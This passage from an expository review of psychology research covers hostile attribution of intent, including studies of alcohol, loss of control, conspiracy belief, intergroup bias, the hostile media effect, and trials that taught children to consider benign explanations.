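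The wording of the sentences may also have influenced the answers. English speakers usually say so when somebody did something by accident, so a listener who hears only that "she broke the vase" has some reason to think she meant to. "Set the house on fire" also sounds like arson. Participants may have relied on what they know about how people describe events, and might judge the same acts differently if they saw them happen. The sentences also have no correct answers, so a rise in judgments of intent under time pressure doesn't show that the hurried group was wrong more often.

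Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that hurried participants were no more likely than others to judge ambiguous acts intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts than to intentional ones. This counts against Rosset's account, because if people have to override a first impression of intention before calling something an accident, accidents should take longer to judge. Speed is an imperfect measure of this, since some accidents are very easy to recognize, but the study still contradicts her most direct evidence that people see intention by default.

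### Alcohol

Alcohol weakens the effortful thinking that Rosset's second stage requires, so she and four colleagues expected drunk people to see more intention. For *There Is No Such Thing as an Accident* (Bègue, Bushman et al., 2010), they recruited 92 French men for what they described as a food-tasting session. Half the men drank a cocktail with enough alcohol to bring their blood alcohol to about 0.10%, and half drank one without any. The researchers told half of each group that the drink contained alcohol and the other half that it didn't.

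The men then judged 50 sentences. Fifteen described acts that could only be deliberate, such as "He buttoned his jacket", and 15 described events that could only be accidental, such as "She caught a cold". The men classified 98% and 99% of these correctly, so even the drunk ones evidently understood the task. The other 20 sentences were ambiguous, such as "He deleted the email". Among the 80 men whose data Bègue and colleagues could use, these were the shares of ambiguous acts judged intentional:

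| | Told the drink contained alcohol | Told it did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| Drank no alcohol | 40% | 32% | 36% |

On average, drunk men judged about one and a half more sentences out of 20 to be intentional (d = 0.43). The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic, an F of 3.75 with 76 degrees of freedom, gives a p of about .057, just above that level.

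In the table, drunk and sober men differed only when they thought they hadn't drunk any alcohol. This is also odd, because if alcohol impairs the second stage, it should do so whatever people believe about their drink. Men who knew they were drinking may have tried harder to compensate, but that wouldn't explain why sober men saw more intention when they wrongly thought they were drinking. There were only about 20 men in each group, so chance could have produced much of this pattern.

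Bègue and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain bar fights, where a drunk person may take a harmless bump for a provocation. Most of their ambiguous acts did have bad outcomes, and they cite earlier studies in which alcohol made people see situations as more hostile. But they asked only whether each act was deliberate, and alcohol also weakens self-restraint, which could cause fights without changing anyone's attributions. Even the drunk men called more than half of the ambiguous acts accidents.

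### Keeping the mind busy

Alcohol and time pressure don't isolate the effort that Rosset had in mind, because alcohol impairs many abilities at once and a deadline can make people anxious. A more specific test is to fill people's working memory, the small store of information they can hold in mind at one time, and see whether they infer more intention.

Researchers tested this with 42 people in a laboratory and 323 people online. Participants held no digits, one digit or six digits in memory while they watched a film of a finger moving down on a key. They believed that in some films the person pressed the key and in others a mechanism under the key pulled the finger down, but they always saw the same film, in which the mechanism pulled the finger.

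Participants called the movement intentional in about 62% of trials in the laboratory and 61% online. These percentages are more informative than the answers to Rosset's sentences, because the task has no wording that could mislead participants and the researchers know what caused each movement. Participants seem to lean modestly toward intention, although they may just have assumed that people press keys more often than machines pull fingers. In a similar task, people said they judged by cues such as the movement's speed and the hand's posture, so they were at least trying to use evidence.

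Memory load made little difference:

| Digits held in memory | Judged intentional, laboratory | Judged intentional, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 59% |
| One | 65% | 61% |
| Six | 62% | 63% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. The online difference between participants given no digits and those given six was about four percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so the true effect could be as large as the seven points Bègue and colleagues found for alcohol. Online participants given six digits also remembered them almost as well as those given one, and some may have written the digits down.

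Another set of five studies suggests that people may have this kind of default for some acts but not others. People judged concrete, low-level behaviours to be intentional regardless of what they knew about the person's state of mind, but took mental states and the social context into account when judging more abstract, high-level behaviours. If this is right, somebody might automatically assume that Owen moved his arm on purpose when he reached across the lunch table, but still consider the evidence before deciding whether he meant to spill the milk, which is the judgment that hostile attribution depends on.

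Rosset's account implies that anyone who judges too harshly could improve by slowing down, whether a child or an AI agent that can spend longer reasoning. But there is little evidence that effort by itself makes people less likely to see intention, and a suspicious person could use the extra time to think of more reasons for suspicion.

### Taking away people's sense of control

In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) focused on motivation rather than mental effort. They argued that lacking control is so unpleasant that people try to make the world seem more orderly, even if the order is imaginary. They reported six experiments on this idea, with about 225 participants in total.

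In the first two experiments, participants had to work out a concept. Some received random feedback unrelated to their answers, to reduce their sense of control, while others received no feedback. Those who got random feedback later expressed a stronger need for structure on a questionnaire. In other experiments, participants described a time when they had either no control or full control. In the fifth, they read that the stock market was either volatile or stable.

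The researchers then measured several kinds of illusory pattern. Participants looked for images in grainy pictures, some of which contained none. They judged whether knocking on wood before a meeting had helped somebody's idea win approval. They also read about ambiguous situations, such as a rise in emails before somebody failed to get a promotion, and rated how likely it was that people had coordinated behind the scenes.

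| How the researchers reduced control | What they measured | Less control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | Images seen in 12 pictures with none | 5.2 | 3.5 | .09 |
| Recalling an uncontrollable event | Belief in a superstitious connection | 4.9 | 3.5 | .05 |
| Recalling an uncontrollable threat | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | .04 |
| Recalling an uncontrollable threat | Perceived likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | .04 |
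| Reading about a volatile market | Bad reports remembered about a company (there were 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | .02 |
| Recalling an uncontrollable event | Images seen in pictures with none | 5.4 | 3.2 to 3.5 | .03 |
| Recalling an uncontrollable event | Perceived likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.8 | 4.2 | .04 |

The last two rows come from an experiment that tested why people who lack control see imaginary patterns. After recalling a lack of control, some participants completed a scale about a value important to them, which usually makes people feel better about themselves. They saw no more images or conspiracies than people who hadn't recalled anything. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that people stop needing imaginary patterns once they feel secure.

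Only the conspiracy ratings have much to do with intention. People can be superstitious about knocking on wood, or have a false memory of a company's bad results, without believing that anyone planned anything. The conspiracy scenarios resemble hostile attribution vignettes because participants have to judge whether others planned a possible harm. But those ratings came from the fourth experiment, which had only about 25 participants, and the sixth, which had 50.

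Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that the consistency of the results made up for it. That consistency is itself a reason for doubt, because small experiments should often miss a real effect. Suppose each of the six experiments had a 30% chance of a significant result, which is generous if the effect was of average size for psychology. The chance of five or more significant results would then be only about 1%, yet five were significant and the sixth came close. Either the true effect was unusually large, the researchers were very lucky, or some unsuccessful results went unreported.

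In the fourth experiment, all the participants recalled something threatening, and only their control over it differed. Whitson and Galinsky took this as evidence that control matters independently of threat. Physical threat also did little to increase agency detection in the experiments with moving dots. A 2011 follow-up, *Lacking Control*, complicates their explanation. In its two experiments, people who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, as Whitson and Galinsky would expect, but people who lacked control in a good situation saw far fewer than those with full control. If people see patterns to compensate for lost control, it is hard to see why losing control in a good situation would have the opposite effect.

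### The effect disappears in larger samples

Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tested the claim again in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). Three of their seven experiments measured magical thinking, one measured conspiracy beliefs, one paranormal beliefs and two agency detection. Reducing people's sense of control had no overall effect on any of these. Their Bayesian analyses, which can support the absence of an effect, gave positive evidence that there was none. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of control experiments and found strong signs that researchers had published mainly experiments that found an effect.

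They drew the fairly narrow conclusion that asking people to recall an uncontrollable event may not be a good way to change how much control they feel. If so, the theory could still be right, because nobody in the experiments had really lost control.

Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, provide some evidence against this defence. They ran six online experiments and analysed data from 1,712 people, more than seven times as many as in the original six experiments. Their first experiment copied Whitson and Galinsky's recall instructions almost word for word. People who recalled an uncontrollable event reported less control over their lives, by more than half a standard deviation, than people who described their previous night's dinner. But they believed slightly less in conspiracies, though not significantly so.

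In the other experiments, Stojanov and colleagues changed the method in several ways to look for the effect, but none of the changes made any difference. They asked participants to list ten uncontrollable situations instead of describing one. They dropped the questions about control, in case answering them had restored people's confidence. They compared conspiracy theories in which somebody is in charge, such as governments controlling the weather, with theories about a secret alien base in Antarctica, because only the first kind offers the reassurance that someone is in control. They also had some participants read about the American government's incompetent response to Hurricane Katrina, so that those participants couldn't take comfort in the government instead.

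The pooled effect was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.13. The conspiracy result in Whitson and Galinsky's fourth experiment works out at nearly 0.9. Stojanov and colleagues also calculate that Whitson and Galinsky's first experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of average size. They put the chance at 88% for a study by Nyhan and Zeitzoff in the Middle East and North Africa, which found no effect on conspiracy beliefs.

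*Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) pooled 45 results from 23 published and unpublished studies, including those six. The average effect was not significant (d = −0.05). It didn't depend on how researchers had reduced control or on who took part, so the online samples probably don't explain the failures. The expected effect did appear more often when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about general suspicion. That might be a real exception, but confirming it would take a new study designed to test it.

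### Lasting powerlessness and belief in hidden agents

A conspiracy theory attributes an important event to a group that secretly intended it, usually to do harm. This resembles hostile attribution on a larger scale, and the two seem to be connected. People who tend to see ambiguous acts as deliberate also tend to endorse more conspiracy theories, as do people who attribute human qualities to animals and objects. *Connecting the dots* found that conspiracy beliefs also correlate with seeing patterns in random sequences. Some conspiracies, such as Watergate, are real, so believing in one isn't necessarily an error.

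Lasting powerlessness has predicted belief in conspiracies more consistently than brief losses of control have. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. People who felt powerless believed more in conspiracies, with a medium-to-large correlation, and so did people who felt they had little control over society and politics. Feeling little control over one's own life was almost unrelated to belief in conspiracies (r = .04). This doesn't fit the theory that people invent conspiracies to make up for a lack of personal control. It also differs from the online experiments, where people who felt less control over their lives believed somewhat more in conspiracies (r of about .22 to .24).

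Some of the correlation with powerlessness may come from overlap between the questions. Someone who agrees that ordinary people have no influence over politics already accepts part of the claim that a secret group runs it. People without power may also have been treated worse by those who have it. If so, their greater expectation of hostile intentions could be partly accurate.

Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that powerlessness makes people believe in conspiracies. Across all the motives Biddlestone and colleagues examined, effects in experiments were roughly half as large as correlations. Conspiracy theories may also make people feel powerless. Stojanov and colleagues describe an experiment by Jolley and Douglas in which people felt more powerless after reading conspiracy theories about vaccines.

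Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether distress comes before belief in conspiracy theories or after it. Fox (2025), in *Do stress, depression and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories*, surveyed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom seven times at monthly intervals. The results supported only one of 15 preregistered hypotheses, which was that when people became more anxious, their belief in conspiracy theories later rose, and the rise was slight. Fifteen independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one 54% of the time, so this result needs replication. Fox measured distress rather than powerlessness, but loss of control is supposed to increase belief in conspiracy theories by distressing people, and the study found little evidence that distress has much effect.

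Real events can remove more control than laboratory tasks do. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022) studied people on the losing side of a political referendum and people hit by tornadoes. The referendum losers came to believe more in conspiracies, but they also had a political reason to distrust the winners. The tornado victims are more informative because tornadoes hit people regardless of their politics. Their belief in weather-related conspiracies increased, and changes in their sense of control predicted changes in those beliefs.

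In her doctoral thesis, *Conspiracy theory beliefs*, Stojanov (2020) tentatively concluded that losing control leads people to believe in conspiracies only under particular conditions, such as when the loss is extreme and an available conspiracy theory explains it. This would explain why laboratory experiments failed to find the effect, since the loss was mild and the theories were unrelated to it. But she proposed this explanation after the simpler theory had failed, which makes it somewhat convenient. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before a disaster and then compare victims who had heard a relevant conspiracy theory with victims who hadn't.

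## An ambiguous shove and a news broadcast: hostility seen in outsiders and neutral parties

Time pressure, alcohol and a loss of control are all thought to affect how people judge an act, but even a calm, sober observer may judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. Duncan tested this in *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (1976) by showing 104 white undergraduates a shove and varying the race of the men involved.

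### The same shove from different men

The students watched a videotape of two men talking, which they believed was happening live in another room. At six points they classified the behaviour they had just seen, using a modified version of Interaction Process Analysis, which sorts what people do in a discussion into categories. The discussion became heated, and one man gave the other an ambiguous shove. Each man was black in some versions and white in others, which made four combinations.

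According to Knowt's *duncan*, a set of student notes on the paper, 75% of viewers called the shove violent when the man shoving was black, and only 17% did when he was white. Viewers were most likely to see violence when a black man shoved a white man, then when a black man shoved a black man, then when a white man shoved a black man, and least likely when a white man shoved a white man. So the race of the man shoving mattered more than the race of the man he shoved. Viewers also tended to explain a black man's shove by his personality and a white man's by the situation.

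The difference is far too large to be chance. But Duncan chose a borderline act, and when most viewers are nearly undecided, a modest difference in what they expect can move many of them from one category to another. The result therefore doesn't mean that viewers thought a black man was four times as likely to be violent. The men's race would probably have mattered much less if one had punched the other or shaken his hand. Viewers were also judging how violent the shove was, not whether it was an accident.

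Feeling attacked may have influenced the aggressive children in Dodge and Frame's experiment, but it is unlikely to explain the answers Duncan's students gave, because they were watching strangers.

Different actors have to play the parts in this kind of experiment, so the shoves can't have been identical. Nabors had the same problem in *Interpreting Aggression* with a video in which a waiter spills water on a customer, who accuses him of doing it on purpose. The 300 participants blamed a white waiter more than a black one, the opposite of what Nabors had predicted. But Nabors admits that the white actor performed so badly that he seemed to spill the water deliberately. The result is therefore weak evidence about race, but it shows how easily an actor's performance can produce a racial difference in either direction.

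In *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions* (1980), Sagar and Schofield showed 40 black and 40 white sixth-grade boys a variety of ambiguously aggressive acts. Both groups rated the same acts as more mean and threatening when a black person performed them. The variety of acts makes it less likely that one odd performance explains the result.

The black boys' ratings show that the bias isn't simply loyalty to one's own group. They had presumably learned the same stereotype as their white classmates or drawn the same conclusion from what they saw at school. Unlike Duncan's students, the boys mostly judged each person's character by what he did. They could apparently think an act was meaner because of the actor's race without concluding that he was a worse person.

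Correll, Park and Judd cite both experiments when discussing Amadou Diallo, an unarmed black man killed by New York police officers in 1999. The officers could not tell what he was reaching for, and the researchers suggest they may have relied on a stereotype to interpret the movement. Nobody can establish this for a single case, but it is a plausible example of how dangerous such a bias could be when people must act immediately.

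### Good and bad acts by insiders and outsiders

In 1979, the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew used Duncan's experiment and two other studies to support a broader theory. He proposed that people explain the behaviour of their own group generously and that of other groups harshly, and called this the ultimate attribution error. The theory makes four predictions:

| | Good act | Bad act |
|---|---|---|
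| By a member of one's own group | His character: "we look after people" | His circumstances: "he'd had a terrible day" |
| By an outsider | Luck, unusual effort, circumstances, or "he isn't like the rest of them" | His character: "that's what they're like" |

The prediction about outsiders' good acts matters most for whether people can correct a prejudice. Somebody who expects hostility from a group should become less suspicious after meeting friendly members of it. If he treats every friendly member as an exception, he will be just as suspicious of the next one. This would be an error in updating, even if his original expectation was reasonable.

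But blaming someone's character differs from believing that he meant harm. A boy who says Owen spilled the milk because Owen is clumsy blames his character but doesn't accuse him of doing it on purpose. Evidence for Pettigrew's theory is therefore only indirect evidence about hostile attribution.

In 1990, Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies of Pettigrew's theory and found limited support for it. People tended to give their own group more credit for good acts and less blame for bad ones, to explain away other groups' successes, and to explain differences between groups in ways that flattered their own. But a study that found the pattern on one measure often failed to find it on another, so the bias is less universal than Pettigrew had predicted.

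In *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region*, Hunter and Stringer (1999) tested the theory where it should have worked well, among 114 teenage boys at religiously segregated schools in Northern Ireland. The boys imagined, for example, that somebody drove through a puddle and splashed them, or gave them a lift in the rain. The person's name and school indicated his religion, as with David Cavendish of Ballymena Grammar or Patrick O'Hagan of Saint Joseph's. The boys then chose one of four explanations, two about the person's character, such as "that's just the way he is", and two about circumstances. The table gives the share of answers that referred to character.

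| Boys who judged | Good act by own group | Good act by other group | Bad act by own group | Bad act by other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 60% | 52% | 42% | 48% |
| Protestant | 64% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

The Catholic boys followed Pettigrew's pattern, though the differences were only six to eight percentage points. The Protestant boys judged the two groups almost identically. They also attributed Catholics' good acts to character more often than Catholics' bad acts, which researchers usually take as a sign of favouring the other group.

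Hunter and Stringer suggest that Catholics showed more bias because they had lower status in Northern Ireland and thought this was unfair. That may be right, but it can't explain why the black boys in Sagar and Schofield's study judged black people more harshly. Hunter and Stringer also suggest that the Protestant boys' answers hid a subtler bias, in which the boys treated well-behaved Catholics as special cases. They concede that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. It is hard to see what answers the boys could have given to refute a theory that counts equal treatment as hidden prejudice.

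### The same news for both sides

People can also see hostility in neutral parties. In a telephone survey three days before the 1980 American presidential election, two thirds of 160 voters said the media had been fair. Among those who disagreed, 89% thought the media were biased against their own candidate. This doesn't show that these voters were wrong, because supporters of different candidates may have been following different news.

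In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. Within the next few weeks, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network coverage of the massacre and of Israel's possible responsibility for it, in a study published as *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings. Most watched in small groups that included all three kinds of viewer.

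| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of the coverage (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

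Each side thought that the coverage favoured the other and would turn neutral viewers against its own side. This is now called the hostile media effect. Each side also thought that the editors personally sympathized with its opponents. This belief comes closest to hostile attribution, since viewers drew a conclusion about people from a report they disliked. Vallone and colleagues write that partisans believed the slant was intentional, but the answers about the editors' sympathies don't establish that, because an editor can favour one side and still try to be fair.

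Fairness is a matter of opinion, but the researchers could have checked the students' answers about favourable and unfavourable references with at least a rough count, and they didn't. The neutral students answered much as the pro-Israeli students did, so the pro-Israeli students may have remembered the broadcasts fairly accurately and the pro-Arab students inaccurately. Vallone and colleagues warn against this conclusion because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean toward Israel. Neutral students who knew more about the conflict also placed the slant about midway between the two sides' ratings.

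On both sides, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side in the coverage (correlations of .31 and .41). They also cared more about the conflict, which makes it hard to separate the effects of knowledge and emotion.

### How large and how common the effect is

The effect doesn't always appear. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles after the 1980 election, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over.

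In 2011, Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies and found a moderate average effect (r = .296). The effect was stronger among people more involved in the issue, but it also appeared among people who weren't very involved. It was about as strong in surveys as in experiments, though the surveys are weaker evidence because respondents may have seen different news.

Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, criticized Hansen and Kim's statistical methods and ran a new analysis limited to experiments in which both sides saw the same material. The average difference between opposing partisans was 0.67 standard deviations, which is close to Hansen and Kim's result when converted to the same scale and about twice the average difference in hostile attribution between more and less aggressive children. In Krismer's data, however, more involved people did not show a significantly larger effect.

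The Beirut study had the largest effect of the 46 results in the analysis, at 2.24, and later studies have tended to find smaller ones, so it is a poor guide to the effect's usual size. Krismer's average also measures only how far apart the two sides were. A large difference doesn't always mean that both sides thought the news was hostile to them, because one side may have thought it was fair.

The consequences may be limited too. In two preregistered online experiments with about 800 Americans each, partisans thought neutral news was biased when it came from an outlet associated with the other side, but this had little effect on their willingness to share it. Kaufhold (2024) tested 1,332 Americans using Fox News and MSNBC, and found that partisans thought the other side's content was hostile but didn't think the outlets themselves were.

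### Why both sides see hostility

The hostile media effect is puzzling because people often do the opposite with research, reading mixed results as support for their own side. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which had mixed results. Each side accepted the findings it liked, criticized the ones it didn't, and became more convinced of its own view.

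Opposing partisans can both see the same report as biased because they judge it by different standards. Lee Ross told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think somebody who calls it grey is biased. In the Beirut study, pro-Israeli students assigned Israel an average of 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. A broadcast implying 40% would seem 18 points too harsh on Israel to the average pro-Israeli student and 17 points too lenient to the average pro-Arab one. Both would have understood the broadcast, though at least one was wrong about Israel's share of the responsibility.

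This explanation also fits the capital punishment experiment. People who have spent years accepting favourable evidence and rejecting the rest will sincerely believe the evidence is on their side, so a balanced report will seem to give the other side too much credit.

**Selective recall.** Partisans may notice or remember attacks on their side better than praise. The students' answers about favourable and unfavourable references in the Beirut coverage fit this, although the two sides may have remembered the same remarks and classified them differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides still disagreed about the slant after Vallone and colleagues controlled for what each side remembered. Several later studies also found the effect in people who mainly remembered points in their own favour.

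Gunther and Schmitt proposed in 2004 that people judge a message more suspiciously when they think it will reach many others, who might be misled. They gave people the same text about genetically modified food as either a newspaper article or a student essay. In Krismer's analysis, the two sides differed by 0.81 for the article and 0.12 for the essay. Gunther and Liebhart found a similar contrast in 2006, but in 2012 Brubaker found an effect of about 0.5 for both large and small audiences. Readers may expect more balance from a newspaper than from a student, so audience size may not be what matters.

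Perloff, reviewing 30 years of this research, adds that some people believe the media are hostile before they see a particular report. This belief is a prior, like the expectations of a child who has learned that classmates pick on him. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from most of the evidence how much each contributes. Different standards seem to be the best-supported explanation, because the two sides' views of the massacre were so far apart that they would disagree about almost any broadcast.

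### Referees, teachers and monitors

Vallone and colleagues suggest that sports referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators may face the same accusations as the editors. Suppose a teacher has to rule on the spilled milk. Leo is sure Owen did it on purpose, and Owen knows he didn't. The teacher, who didn't see it happen, says it could have been deliberate or an accident. Leo thinks the teacher is protecting Owen, while Owen thinks the teacher is half accusing him. If Leo already expects hostility from other people, he may now expect it from the teacher too.

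Mediators sometimes mistakenly take complaints from both sides as a sign that they are being fair. Any broadcast that assigned Israel between 22% and 57% of the responsibility would have seemed too harsh to the average pro-Israeli student and too lenient to the average pro-Arab one. If the right figure were 25%, a broadcast that implied 55% would be badly wrong but would still draw complaints from both sides.

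Developers could face this problem if they use one AI agent to monitor others or settle their disputes. Two agents that disagree about who damaged a file might both report that the monitor is biased, and their complaints would be weak evidence of whether it is. Developers could test the monitor better by staging incidents in which they know what happened and checking its rulings against the facts. They could also repeat each incident with only the agents' names or makers changed, much as Duncan changed the men in the video. This would help show whether the monitor judges the same act differently depending on who did it, perhaps because of group biases it picked up in training. The comparison is easier with software than it was for Duncan, because the two logs can be otherwise identical.

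## Trials that taught people to consider benign explanations

If assuming that others mean harm makes children aggressive, teaching suspicious children to consider innocent explanations should make them less aggressive. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s in randomized trials, which, unlike surveys, can rule out the possibility that something else, such as a violent home, causes both the suspicion and the aggression.

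But a trial can succeed in one respect and fail in others. Suppose Leo takes a course built around stories of ambiguous provocations. Afterwards he may give fewer hostile answers to such stories, give Owen the benefit of the doubt in the lunchroom, or shove fewer people. His answers to the stories don't show what he thinks of Owen, because he may just have learned what adults want him to say. And even if he now judges Owen fairly, he may still shove people for other reasons.

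### The BrainPower lessons

Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham developed one of the earliest programmes of this kind, called BrainPower. *Reducing aggressive behavior and increasing motivation in school* (Hudley, Graham and Taylor, 2007) describes its 12 lessons, which children in grades 3 to 6 usually take twice a week in groups of six. Each group includes four unusually aggressive children and two others. This gives the aggressive children better-behaved company and lets the other two revise their opinion of the aggressive children.

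The early lessons train children to tell accidental, helpful and hostile acts apart. In "The Intention Detective", they spend two days on the playground collecting evidence about what other people intend, and then explain to the group how they classified it. Later lessons deal with acts whose cause is unclear. The children act out a scene, such as a classmate spilling milk on them, list possible causes, sort these into deliberate and accidental ones, and discuss which would be a good guess. The final lessons cover how to respond, including rules for real danger, such as finding an adult at once if somebody threatens them.

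The playground exercise could make a child better at reading evidence. The lessons on unclear acts instead teach children to start by assuming that such acts are accidents, which in Bayesian terms lowers their prior for hostile intent. The group leader recommends this assumption partly because children who make it keep their friends and get into less trouble with adults. Those benefits are good reasons to treat Owen as if he had been clumsy, but they aren't evidence that he was.

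In the first trial, published in 1993, Hudley and Graham randomly assigned just over 100 African-American boys to BrainPower, to a placebo course that trained attention, or to no course. They included the placebo course because boys might behave better simply from being taken out of class for something special. Teachers rated the boys' behaviour without knowing which course each boy was taking or whether the researchers had classed him as aggressive.

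After the lessons, boys who had taken BrainPower saw less hostile intent in hypothetical stories, said they would feel less angry, and were less inclined to approve of retaliation. Boys in the other two groups did not change significantly. The BrainPower boys' answers are weak evidence on their own, because these boys had just spent six weeks discussing similar stories.

Hudley and Graham therefore also had each aggressive boy work with a partner, within a month of the lessons, on a puzzle that, unknown to him, had no solution. Aggressive boys who had taken BrainPower were less likely than those in the other two groups to think their partner had made them fail on purpose. They were also less angry and less verbally aggressive. Because the failure and the partner were real, this is much better evidence that the lessons affected how boys judged real people.

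Teachers' ratings of aggression also fell significantly among aggressive boys who took BrainPower, but not in the other groups. This doesn't establish that the groups differed from each other. If two thirds of the boys were aggressive, as in the usual BrainPower group, each condition had only about 24 aggressive boys. The lessons had no effect on the schools' disciplinary records, although those records included offences such as truancy, which the lessons didn't address.

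Hudley and colleagues say they don't teach children that all behaviour is benign, because some children live among peers who do want to hurt them. Fewer hostile answers are therefore an improvement only if the boys can still recognize deliberate harm. Their reported results don't show whether the boys could do this. A boy who had learned to answer "accident" every time would have scored very well on the ambiguous stories.

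### A larger trial and a year's follow-up

The next trial involved 384 African-American and Latino boys at four elementary schools. It had the same three conditions, but trained classroom aides ran the groups instead of graduate students, which made it a more realistic test of what a school could do on its own.

Again, the aggressive boys who took BrainPower gave fewer hostile answers to the stories. Hudley and colleagues write that hostile attribution, anger and approval of aggression were still lower than in the comparison groups after 12 months, but other researchers have written that the improvement in attributions was gone by then.

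Teachers rated self-control this time instead of aggression, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Hudley and colleagues then counted the aggressive boys whose ratings had improved enough to be closer to the average for nonaggressive boys than to the average for aggressive boys.

| | BrainPower | Placebo course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line by the end of the lessons | 43% | 21% | 18% |
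| Share of these who had slipped back after 12 months | 28% | half | half |

These percentages imply that about 31% of the BrainPower boys improved and stayed improved, compared with about 10% of the others. This difference would be impressive for a dozen lessons, but it is hard to reconcile with the average ratings. If twice as many boys improved and the average hardly differed, either many of the improvements were small changes that crossed the cutoff, or other boys in the BrainPower group got worse. *Attributional Bias and Reactive Aggression* (Hudley and Friday, 1996) also listed independent observations of the boys' behaviour among the outcomes, but Hudley and colleagues give no results from these in their later summary.

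The study's best evidence about the mechanism comes from the aggressive boys who took BrainPower. At the end of the lessons, teachers rated the boys who saw less hostility in the stories as having better self-control (r = −.51). By six months the correlation had shrunk to −.28. The other groups mostly showed no significant relationship. We would expect this if the lessons worked by changing attributions, but also if attentive boys learned the right answers and had better self-control anyway.

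A third study added BrainPower to an after-school club for children in public housing. The 46 club members generally did better than 40 similar children who weren't in the club. This is weak evidence that the lessons helped, because the children weren't randomly assigned and the researchers counted only club members who had attended at least 75% of the BrainPower activities. The members who dropped out may have been the most difficult.

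Hudley and her colleagues later expanded the course to 32 lessons, some of which taught boys to admit what they had done, apologize, make amends and promise it wouldn't happen again. In a randomized trial with 66 boys, those who took the course more often accepted an apology or excuse from a child in a story, though they were no more willing to forgive him. Teaching apologies is promising because Owen could prevent a fight by saying sorry before Leo has to guess why Owen spilled the milk. In a 1984 experiment by Dodge and two colleagues, aggressive children judged filmed provocations more accurately when the cues to the other child's intention were clearer.

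### Ten years of Fast Track

Fast Track, which Dodge helped to design, was far larger and enrolled children who were already aggressive at age 5 or 6. McCabe, Godwin and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* that teachers at 55 schools in poor or high-crime areas rated 9,594 kindergarten children between 1991 and 1993. Parents of the worst-behaved 40% answered questions about behaviour at home. The researchers enrolled 891 of the children with the highest scores. They randomly assigned groups of schools to the programme or a control condition, and 445 children were offered Fast Track while 446 were not.

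Children in the programme learned to picture a traffic light when they had a problem. At red they stopped and calmed down. At yellow they considered other explanations for what had happened (perhaps the other child hadn't seen them) and thought of several responses. At green they tried one and checked whether it worked.

The emphasis on slowing down came from laboratory work. In a 1981 study by Dodge and Joseph Newman, boys gathered evidence in a detective game before deciding what another child had intended. Aggressive boys decided sooner, on less evidence, and they saw too much hostility only when they answered quickly. The boys set their own pace, so this doesn't show that haste caused the error. The 1987 experiment by Dodge and Somberg is better evidence for the calming part. When children relaxed before judging a provocation, the difference between aggressive and nonaggressive children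 almost disappeared.

The traffic light was a small part of Fast Track, which ran from first grade to tenth grade and cost about $58,000 per child. Children practised social skills in friendship groups, had supervised play sessions with classmates, and had reading tuition three times a week in the first year. Their teachers taught the whole class about emotions and self-control. Parents attended groups on consistent, less harsh discipline, and staff visited them at home. In later years some children had adult mentors, and the programme also covered drugs, relationships and finding a job.

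After the first year, the children in Fast Track scored 0.12 to 0.36 standard deviations higher than the control group on recognizing emotions and solving social problems, but they were no less likely to see hostile intent. After three years, they saw less hostile intent than the control group, by 0.14 standard deviations. Dodge interprets this as a sign that hostile attribution is a habit that is particularly hard to change.

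Playground observers had already recorded less aggressive and disobedient behaviour after the first year (d = 0.31), so the programme apparently reduced aggression before it changed attributions. The researchers may have missed a small early change in attributions, but one too small to detect could hardly have caused most of the improvement in behaviour.

### How much of the effect ran through attribution

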